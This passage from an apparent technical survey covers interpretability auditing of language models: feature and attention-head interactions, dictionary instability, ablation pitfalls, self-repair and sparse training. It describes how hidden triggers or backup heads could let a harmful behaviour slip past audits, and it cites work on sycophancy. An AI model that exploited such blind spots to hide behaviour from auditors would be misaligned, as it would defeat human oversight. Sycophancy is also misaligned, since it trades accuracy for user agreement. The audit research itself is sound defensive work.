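The baseline is part of an interaction's definition, so results from different baselines measure different quantities and are not noisy measurements of the same one. If a pair has an interaction of 0.30 with zeros as the baseline and −0.05 with averages, each with a standard error of 0.02, the midpoint of 0.125 has no useful interpretation.

The strength of a replacement matters as well as its kind. Méloux and colleagues altered prompts for GPT-2 Small by adding random noise to the token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits they found changed with the amplitude, and their overlap was most variable at around 0.2. Trying several amplitudes shows whether a result depends on the amplitude chosen.

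### Variation between dictionaries

Query-key terms also vary with the random seed used to train the sparse autoencoder, because different seeds can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. The shared fraction was 42% with 32,768 features for a layer of Pythia-160M and 30% with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

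Interactions are even harder to reproduce than individual features, because every feature in the interaction has to recur. If features recur independently at a rate of 42%, about 18% of pairs will recur. At a rate of 30%, 9% of pairs and under 3% of triples will recur.

Larger dictionaries tend to be less stable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched between seeds in a dictionary of 512 features, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the largest also allowed twice as many active features. The dictionaries that describe a model in the most detail may therefore produce the least repeatable lists of feature pairs.

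Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They used a looser test that compares only decoder directions, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average. Most features reappeared in almost all of the other dictionaries or almost none. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

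This is reassuring for an auditor explaining ordinary behaviour, but less so for one searching for hidden triggers. Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, and a trigger could well be a rare string of characters. An auditor who ignores unstable features might discard the one that responds to the trigger.

Unstable features change direction between seeds, but together they span much the same region of the model's activations, so they are not just noise. An auditor can therefore add up the query-key terms of a group of related features. The sum may stay the same when another dictionary divides the region differently, for example by splitting one term of 6 into four terms of 1.5. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from features that recurred across seeds. These were more stable and reconstructed activations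 almost as accurately.

A proper test of whether features are stable has to retrain the dictionary from a different starting point. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained dictionaries for PaliGemma 2, a model that handles images and text, and found that 84% of features kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. But over 99.5% also kept their position in the dictionary's numbering. Independent runs number their features arbitrarily, so these runs probably shared a starting point. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of another type of autoencoder to a shared starting point.

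### What to report

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets, and they describe this threshold as tentative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends reporting the stability of features across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. For an interaction, a reader needs to know:

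- which output and parts the auditor studied, which index and maximum order they used, and what replaced the removed parts
- the estimate in the output's own units, its standard error, the number of runs and the way the auditor drew the masks
- how many groups the search covered, which correction the auditor applied, and the result on held-out prompts
- the number of prompts, with separate results for each template and each plausible baseline
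- how often the features involved reappear in dictionaries trained from other starting points, and the reconstruction error of each dictionary

For example, an entry might give a Banzhaf interaction of 0.31 with a standard error of 0.03, from 320 held-out prompts. It would also include the range across eight templates (0.05 to 0.52) and the number of retrained dictionaries in which both features reappeared (nine of ten). A note would record that the pair was one of 40 retested after a search of 10,000 pairs.

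An auditor who finds nothing should report the smallest interaction that the search would probably have detected. With a standard error of 0.025 and a Bonferroni correction for 523,776 pairs, an interaction has to be about 0.15 for the search to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The search could easily miss an interaction of 0.10, even one present on every prompt.

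## Interactions between whole attention heads

An auditor can avoid the instability of feature dictionaries by studying interactions between whole attention heads instead. A model's architecture fixes its heads, so two auditors of the same model always study the same units. There are also few enough heads that researchers can already measure how groups of them interact, although each head may use thousands of feature pairs.

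### Joint ablation and its confusing signs

To ablate a head is to replace its output, usually with zeros or with its average over many texts. Joint ablation does this to several heads in the same run. Let $D_i$ be the damage from removing head $i$ from the intact model, meaning the fall in the output, and let $D_{ij}$ be the damage from removing $i$ and $j$ together. Writing out the terms gives

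$$D_{ij} - D_i - D_j = -\Delta_{ij}F(N\setminus\{i,j\}).$$

The minus sign is easy to overlook. This table uses invented numbers for three pairs of heads:

| Relationship | Without first | Without second | Without both | Joint damage minus sum | Discrete derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each needs the other | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | +2 (synergy) |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second is a backup | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | +1.5 | −1.5 (redundancy) |

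Many ablation studies use the labels the other way round. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), on medical language models, and *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on a particle physics transformer, both call two components redundant when removing them together does less damage than the sum of removing each alone. In the particle physics model, removing two heads separately caused damage totaling 2.244, but removing both caused only 0.732. At least one head must therefore have caused 1.122 or more by itself, and removing the other as well undid part of the harm. Heads that could replace each other would show the opposite pattern, with little damage until both were gone. An auditor should check a study's sign convention before taking "redundant" to mean "replaceable".

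### All subsets of ten heads in GPT-2

Aghilar and colleagues follow the sign of the discrete derivative. They studied ten heads of GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. The output was the logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) of the correct name minus that of the other name. They replaced the outputs of removed heads with averages, left the other 134 heads intact, and ran all 1,024 subsets of the ten heads on five samples of 30 prompts. This took about 21 minutes on a single processor.

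The method scores synergy and redundancy separately for each pair of heads. The strongest synergy was between an induction head and heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Across four such pairs, synergy averaged 0.383 and redundancy 0.003. The strongest redundancy, 0.226, was between the same induction head and a head that detects repeated words, and this pair had zero synergy. These two heads can apparently substitute for each other.

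Some statements in the paper don't match its own numbers. It names one pair as the most synergistic, with a net score of 0.193, but that pair belongs to a group of four that averages 0.380, so at least one other pair must score higher. It also says heads with the same role are mainly redundant, but on average both groups of same-role heads show more synergy than redundancy.

The results for single heads show how much depends on context. Each number is the gain in the logit difference from restoring one head:

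| Head | Role | Other nine removed | Smallest gain in any context | Largest gain in any context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.441 |
| 9.9 | Copies a name | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.534 |
| 10.0 | Copies a name | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.783 |
| 9.6 | Copies a name | 0.153 | −1.214 | 0.191 |
| 8.6 | Steers attention from the repeated name | 0.467 | 0.320 | 1.815 |

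Aghilar and colleagues describe heads 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0 as nearly invisible to methods that test one head at a time. That fits the first two, but head 10.0 has a clear negative effect. The test also restores one head while the other nine are missing, and a head that contributes nothing under those conditions could still matter if it were removed from a working model.

In an extension to 26 heads, 204 of the 325 pairs showed net synergy and the other 121 showed net redundancy. The gain from restoring head 8.6 by itself fell from 0.467 to 0.017 because 16 more heads were missing. A head's score therefore depends on which other heads the auditor chooses to include.

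### Groups of 96 heads in Llama

A set of 96 attention heads has too many subsets to test them all. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, their boosted-tree method, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the high-school US history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately. For each group, they ran 5,000 random subsets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 questions, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

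They then used the fitted surrogate to decide which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on the remaining 111 questions. Models that kept the heads chosen by ProxySPEX were more accurate than those that kept the heads chosen by a LASSO, which ignores interactions, or the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. This held for all three groups of layers at all three sizes tested, with margins from about 1% to 11%. One question changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, so the smallest margins are weak evidence on their own. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence that interactions help predict which heads a model can do without.

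The squared Fourier coefficients of a surrogate show how much of its variation over random masks comes from each kind of effect:

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Interactions within a layer make up a larger share in later layers, but part of this could come from the method. Butler and colleagues set the removed heads to zero and scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in the layer to compensate, doubling them if half the heads were missing. Each head's contribution then depends on how many others in the layer are present, which creates interactions even between otherwise independent heads. They applied the same scaling at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain why the share grows in later layers. Repeating the experiment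 without the scaling would show how much it matters.

The percentages are also shares, so a large one may still be a small effect if removing late heads barely changes accuracy. The groups cover only nine of the 32 layers and never mix early with late layers, so they can't reveal a late head that replaces an early one.

### When the measure of damage creates the interaction

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, a behaviour of direct interest to auditors in which a model agrees with users at the expense of accuracy. They removed attention heads from Gemma-2-9B and measured the damage as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. For some pairs of heads, removing both did up to 1.74 times as much damage as the sum from removing each alone, which they call synergy. For others, it did as little as 0.16 times the sum,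 which they call redundancy.

These ratios don't establish an interaction. When the changes are small, as they were here, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the change in each token's logit and the variance weights tokens by their probability. If two heads change the logits by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and the changes simply add, the joint divergence is

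$$\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\delta_1) + \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\delta_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(\delta_1,\delta_2).$$

If effects are additive, two heads with identical effects have a ratio of 2, because doubling a change quadruples its variance, and two heads with opposite effects have a ratio of 0. Every pair in the study has a ratio in this range, so the heads may not interact in the logits. The results for larger groups have the same problem, since additive effects of six heads can give any ratio from 0 to 6. Comparing the logit changes directly would show whether the heads interact.

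Counting changed answers can similarly mislead, by making heads seem to back each other up when their effects simply add. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models given an image that conflicts with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases removing any single head was not enough to change the answer. However, removing one head still lowered the original answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. If an answer leads by 3 points and each of three heads contributes 1.1, removing any one head leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all three changes it.

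Some researchers look for synergy in the statistical information that heads' outputs share, without removing any heads. In *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), the score for a pair equals its mutual information, which can't be negative, so its sign can't be used to tell whether the heads cooperate. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) does include ablations, and removing the heads that ranked highest for synergy damaged the model more than removing heads in random order. The ranking therefore finds important heads, but testing for interactions would require subtracting the heads' separate effects.

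### Triples in a single-cell model

Published ablations of triples are rare. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested eight triples of sparse-autoencoder features in Geneformer, a transformer that takes the activity of genes in a cell as input. Because these features are not heads and Geneformer is not a language model, the study is at most a hint about what to expect from triples of heads in language models.

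Kendiukhov removed the features in each triple one at a time, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, then measured the effects on features in a later layer. For triples from the same biological pathway, the joint effect was 0.59 of the sum of the separate effects, compared with 0.74 in an earlier study of 20 pairs. Of 5,000 effects on later features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum, 290 were about equal to it and seven were larger.

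If a later feature needs all three inputs, removing any one switches it off, and removing the other two changes nothing more. The joint effect of removing all three is then one third of the sum of their individual effects. Kendiukhov counts this kind of shortfall as evidence against logic gates that need several features at once, and concludes that the model has none and that redundancy deepens with order. Neither conclusion follows, because such a gate would produce the same kind of shortfall.

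We would expect a lower ratio for triples even without any three-way interaction. Suppose each feature has an effect of 1 and each pair has a joint effect of 1.5, close to the average for these triples. Each pair then falls 0.5 short of the sum of its two effects. With no three-way interaction, the triple would have an effect of $3 - 3\times0.5 = 1.5$, or 0.50 of the sum. The observed ratio of 0.59 is higher, so the third-order term, if anything, partly offsets the pairwise shortfall.

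### Self-repair

When a researcher removes a head, later components receive different inputs and may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one whole attention layer was removed, another increased its contribution to the answer. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts.

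*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect for individual heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, without passing through later layers. If nothing compensated, removing the head would lower the logit by this amount. Self-repair is the part of the expected loss that doesn't appear:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} + \text{change in logit}.$$

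If removing a head with a direct effect of 2 causes a fall of only 0.5, later components have replaced the other 1.5, which is called self-repair. In Pythia-1B, many heads in later layers showed self-repair when each was measured on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, but the repair was usually incomplete.

Capabilities can also survive the loss of several heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads from each of several models eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit the models normally get from repeated text. Removing 184 heads from GPT-2 Large did eliminate the whole benefit, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which is severe general damage. These results don't show whether the remaining heads compensated for the removal (self-repair) or had always shared the work. In either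 case, testing only the strongest heads would have missed much of the mechanism.

### Why "removing it changed nothing" is weak evidence

Suppose a head helps a model carry out a hidden harmful behaviour, and a later head takes over whenever the first is missing. Removing either head alone leaves the behaviour unchanged. An auditor who tests heads one at a time would conclude that neither contributes to the behaviour, although the first does every time the behaviour occurs in the intact model.

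A better test compares the head's direct effect with the total change when the head is removed. A large direct effect with a small total change suggests compensation. The auditor can also hold later heads at their normal outputs while removing the suspect head, which prevents them from compensating. Kamath and colleagues did something similar in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. If several heads can replace one another, the auditor has to remove them together, and finding the right group requires the searches described earlier.

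Partial success needs the same caution. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review an experiment in which suppressing 32 heads linked to toxic language reduced toxic output by 34–51%. The remaining 49–66% came from heads outside the group or from other parts of the model.

Ablation can also overstate a head's importance. Kadem and Zheng note that it can create activations that never occur in normal use, so a behaviour may fail because the model is in an unnatural state, even if the head doesn't normally support that behaviour. Replacing the head's output with its average instead of zeros reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

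### What heads hide about features

Removing a head deletes everything it copies, regardless of why it attends to each token. Measuring an interaction between two heads therefore doesn't show which features are involved, or whether they affect where a head attends or what it copies. The early-layer head in Haiku does three unrelated jobs, so a strong interaction between it and another head could come from any of them.

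Averaging over prompts can also hide interactions between features. If two heads support each other on prompts about one subject and substitute for each other on prompts about another, their average interaction may be zero. Conversely, when a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads, a single feature pair can appear as a network of interacting heads.

Head ablation is still useful for finding a small group of interacting heads to examine. Listing their query-key terms can then suggest which features are responsible. An auditor can test this by changing one of those features only in the inputs to these heads, which leaves their other functions mostly intact.

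## Training models to have fewer connections

The methods so far try to shorten the list of interactions in an already trained model. Developers could instead train a model to have fewer interactions. Several research groups have tried this since late 2025, but they reduced different things. A short online note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes three properties. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most of the numbers in the model's matrices are zero, which implies circuit sparsity if we treat the model's own neurons and residual-stream coordinates as the features. A fourth property, having few active links between tokens, is the easiest to add to an existing model.

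### Closing the links between tokens

An attention edge is a link, within one head, from a token to a token that it reads from. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so an ordinary head has an edge to every token so far. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues add a gate to each edge of a pretrained model and then continue training. For a query $q$ and a key $k$, the gate is open with probability

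$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q\cdot k}}.$$

When a token's gate is closed, the head copies nothing from that token, and the other attention weights stay the same. For example, suppose two tokens have dot products of 8 and −8 with the query. GPT-2 divides these by 8 before the softmax, so an ordinary head would give the tokens 88% and 12% of its attention. The tokens' gates are open with probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.0003, so the second token almost never contributes anything.

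The log odds of an open gate, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal $q\cdot k$, so query-key terms can explain a gate the same way they explain an attention score, using only pairwise interactions. But terms that raise or lower every score equally also affect gates. If we subtract 16 from both dot products in the example, the softmax still gives 88% and 12%, but both gates close.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the model's loss stays below a target:

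$$\min \sum_{\text{layers}} \mathbb{E}\,[\text{open gates}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss} \le \tau.$$

The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above. The targets were 3.50 nats for GPT-2, which started at 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, which started at 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so the typical probability they gave to the correct token fell by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo-7B. Training on one graphics processor took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo-7B.

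On average, 0.22% of the edges in GPT-2 and 0.44% of those in OLMo-7B stayed open. These percentages are hard to compare because the texts had different lengths. GPT-2 processed 64 tokens at a time, which allows 2,080 edges per head if each token can attend to itself and earlier tokens. About five of these were open, so most tokens attended to nothing in a typical head. OLMo-7B processed 512 tokens, and 0.44% of its 131,328 possible edges per head is about 578, or slightly more than one per token. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.2 1B with 8,192 tokens, about 0.4% of edges stayed open, or about 16 per token. That model retrieved facts hidden in long texts as accurately as a version without gates.

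Draye and colleagues then looked for the parts each model needs for a task. They ranked heads and edges by their effect on the answer, as is usual in circuit discovery, and kept the top ones until these accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. On tasks such as the Mary and John sentences, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. On one prompt where GPT-2 had to copy a string of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9.

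These circuits belong to the retrained, sparse model. For two tasks, only about 40–50% of its most important heads were the same as in the original GPT-2. Its open edges overlapped with the original model's strongest edges by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Explaining the sparse model therefore doesn't explain the original, so it helps an auditor mainly if the developer deploys the sparse version.

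### What one open edge still hides

Closing edges makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another. Draye and colleagues built attribution graphs for both versions of GPT-2 to find which attention components carry each connection between features. Accounting for 90% of a connection took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs in the sparse model. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. They did not repeat this analysis for OLMo-7B because training the feature dictionaries would have cost too much.

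A "key–query pair" in that count is one edge, meaning a head and the two tokens it links, not a pair of features. The score for one open edge can still have about 10,000 query-key terms, and the training objective does not penalise them. The closed gates also need explaining, since a gate closes when its terms add up to a low enough score.

For the prompt about the opposite of "large", the researchers listed the five features that most influenced one head's choice of token. Three were about large quantities, one was about comparisons and one was about opposition. They do not report how much of the score these five explain, or how many features the original GPT-2 would need to explain the same share. The evidence so far shows that gated models have fewer edges to explain, but not whether each edge is simpler.

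### Setting most weights to zero

Gating leaves the query and key matrices as dense as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the matrices sparse. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights allowed to be nonzero started at 100% and usually reached its final value halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each location to be nonzero.

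Training a model to have fewer connections limits the couplings in a head. The heads in these models typically had 16 dimensions and read from a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates. If each dimension reads four coordinates on the query side and four on the key side, it creates 16 couplings between coordinates, so the whole head has at most 256 of the 4,194,304 possible couplings. However, these couplings are between individual coordinates, so a concept spread over several coordinates would still involve several couplings.

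To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15. A node is one neuron, one dimension of a head, or one coordinate that a layer reads or writes. They fixed the discarded nodes at their average values and counted the nonzero weights connecting the rest. Circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same loss on general code.

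Part of this difference follows from the training method. If ten neurons read from ten coordinates, a dense model has 100 connections, whether or not all of them matter, while a sparse model has only the connections that remain after training. Counting nodes would be a fairer way to compare how many parts each model needs.

The circuits are better evidence of simplicity, because the researchers could explain some of them completely. In the circuit that closes strings, an early layer computes whether a token is an opening quotation mark and which kind it is. A later head uses the first property to find the mark and copies the second. The query is nearly constant, so the attention score depends on a single key-side feature.

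Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. One head attends almost equally to every token and averages a signal for open brackets. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. From this explanation, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. The same failure occurred in dense models of similar ability. Attention edges and feature interactions are separate counts. For example, the first head reads from every token, but almost no query-key term influences where it attends.

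### Capability and cost

Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense ones. One cause is hardware, since an Nvidia H100 processor performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion with the processing units that can handle scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

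More recent models have not removed this limit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, but sets only 25–90% of each model's weights to zero, so the sparsest still have about 42 million nonzero weights. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described the compute required and scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as challenges.

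Activation sparsity requires fewer extra resources. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. From 35 models of different widths, they estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons overall to reach the same loss. In 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median was 12. But these circuits include only MLP neurons and leave out the attention layers, which stay dense.

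### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A small circuit may solve a task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result of Gao and colleagues. On two of three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one, with size this time measured in nodes. On the third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

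Drori then found several signs that the circuits were misleading. In one test, the pruning had to find a circuit that continues a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this nonsense task, but about 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

In another example, one head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still gets the right answer because the remaining value-side nodes respond almost only to names. An auditor who studied this circuit would miss the query-key terms that the full model uses to find the name.

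Pruned circuits also behaved differently from the full model on new inputs. Drori pruned a model using sentences about two people of opposite genders, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can predict the final pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must have been matching the first person. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that almost always gave the wrong answer on these same-gender sentences.

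Drori points out that these results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. Part of the problem may be that Drori replaced discarded nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori now thinks averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for choosing a pronoun. A commenter on the post suggests a stricter test, which a circuit would pass only if it worked no matter which of the discarded nodes were removed.

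### Describing one weight at a time

Sparse models have few enough nonzero weights that researchers can examine them individually, without choosing a task or pruning anything. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

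To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. A rule passed if the first test undid at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by removing the weight, the second undid at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all positions. For example, suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces this increase to 0.0002, that undoes 80% of it. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0009, that undoes 10%, so the rule passes both tests.

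The strictest test used ten samples of new text. In the Python model from Gao and colleagues, 15.0% of the nonzero weights had a rule that held up reliably, compared with 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models, 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. (The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which does not match any measure in its results table.) The sparse models clearly did better, but most of their nonzero weights still have no reliable description.

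A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules are mostly about the current token and one or two neighbours, so they can't express a condition that depends on the whole conversation. The percentages cover only MLP weights, not the query and key matrices.

### Sparse versions of existing models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way to avoid the inefficiency of training sparse models from scratch. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt with bridges, small learned maps between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that the computation could switch from one model to the other before any attention or MLP layer and still give nearly the same predictions.

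An auditor could then find an understandable node in the sparse model, change it, and carry the change across the bridge to the dense model. In a four-layer dense model, changing the node for the type of quotation mark sharply raised the probability of the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon. Both tests used simple tasks and small models. The researchers propose training bridged models on narrow but important subjects such as deception or refusal, which would take less compute than explaining everything a frontier model does.

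Another approach converts the dense weights directly, using the sparse products that Yan and colleagues fit to each matrix. Replacing all of GPT-2 Small's attention and MLP matrices gave a loss of 3.90, which fine-tuning the nonzero values reduced to 3.44. A similar model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million, reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training data, while the training from scratch used 2.9 billion. The method has also worked on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, but only for a single matrix.

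This work includes a small search for query-key interactions. In each of GPT-2's 144 heads, Yan and colleagues took the 16 strongest query units and 16 strongest key units and calculated all 256 couplings. They then tested the five strongest pairs from each head on three prompts. In the clearest case, removing one query unit changed an attention weight by as much as 0.775. This effect is large, but it is the best of 2,160 pair-prompt combinations. The test also does not isolate the pair, because removing a query unit deletes its terms with every key unit.

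### Why few connections can mean many interactions

The studies count different things, and most of the circuit results come from small models or simple tasks:

| Work | What it counts | Result | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draye and colleagues | Open attention edges | 0.22% and 0.44% | GPT-2 and OLMo-7B on general text |
| Draye and colleagues | Edges in a task's circuit | 5.4–97 times fewer | The same models on simple tasks |
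| Gao and colleagues | Nonzero weights in a task's circuit | About 16 times fewer | Small Python models, two-way choices |
| Korznikov and colleagues | MLP neurons needed for one prediction | Median of 12 | Five-layer model of children's stories |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Nonzero MLP weights with a reliable description | 9.6–15%, against 0.4–1.5% in dense models | Small models of code and stories |

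None of these is a count of the feature pairs that determine an attention score, or of higher-order interactions in the model's output, which can be numerous even when the weights are sparse. An MLP layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 neurons has 16.8 million input weights. If each neuron takes input from only four of the 2,048, 99.8% of the weights are zero, but the layer can still detect 8,192 different conjunctions of four inputs. A neuron in the next layer that combines four of these results can depend on 16 inputs. Such a network could store thousands of rare triggers with very few nonzero weights.

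Yan and colleagues made a similar measurement in one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small after making its weights sparse. They took the 128 units with the strongest effects and calculated the discrete derivative for all 8,128 pairs, leaving every other unit in place. The interaction was about 9% of the typical size of the two units' separate effects for the median pair, at least 10% for 2,130 pairs, and 22% at most. These interactions are moderate but widespread, and they arise in the nonlinear step that follows the sparse weights.

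The number of useful connections between features can also exceed the number of weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Many of these are interference, a side effect of representing many features in few dimensions. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows it in the training text. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by 0.01 nats, while removing 85% raised it by 0.1. More than 2.9 million of the connections were helpful, although a better set of features might reduce that number.

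It is therefore still an open question whether sparse training reduces feature interactions. Researchers could test this directly by training matching dictionaries for the gated and the original GPT-2, then counting the query-key terms needed to account for 90% of the score on each important edge. The same comparison for weight-sparse models would need a dense model with the same loss.

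## Whether fewer measured interactions make dangerous behaviour easier to find

Suppose an auditor measures fewer feature interactions in one of two equally capable models than in the other. That model is easier to audit only if the shorter list still includes the interactions behind any dangerous behaviour and the auditor recognises them. Most arguments about whether fewer measured interactions help are theoretical. The closest experiments are on planted behaviours, hidden triggers and how people use simple models.

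### How a shorter list saves time

An auditor who has 100 hours and needs five minutes to examine each interaction can examine 1,200 of them. If a list contains one harmful interaction and the auditor reads in random order, the chance of reaching it is 12% on a list of 10,000 and 100% on a list of 1,000. Reading the whole list also supports a stronger negative result, because the auditor can report that no listed interaction looked harmful.

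The advantage shrinks if the harmful interaction might be missing from the short list. If it is missing half the time, the auditor still reaches it 50% of the time, much better than 12% with the long list. The long list is better only if shortening it removes the interaction more than 88% of the time.

How the list became short therefore matters. If training removed most of the connections from the model itself, the remaining ones have to produce everything the model does, including any hidden behaviour. If the model is unchanged and only its description is short, the behaviour could depend on something the description leaves out.

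### Compact proofs

A more formal version of the argument concerns how much computation it takes to prove that a model's average loss on a dataset stays below some number. Running the model on every input gives the exact average loss but takes the most computation. Someone who understands how the model works should be able to prove nearly as tight a bound with less computation, so a short (compact) proof is evidence of understanding.

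*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to build such a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary that uses one set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers at once. Let $u$ be the feature activations on an input, $W_l$ the matrix that turns them into approximate activations at layer $l$, and $f_l$ the computation that the layer performs. If the approximation at the previous layer is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, the error at layer $l$ is at most

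$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \big\|f_l(W_{l-1}u) - W_l u\big\|,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. To bound the last term cheaply, the proof considers what the layer would do with each feature $v$ by itself, written $g_v(u_v)$:

$$\big\|f_l(W_{l-1}u) - W_l u\big\| \le \Big\|f_l(W_{l-1}u) - \sum_v g_v(u_v)\Big\| + \Big\|\sum_v g_v(u_v) - W_l u\Big\|.$$

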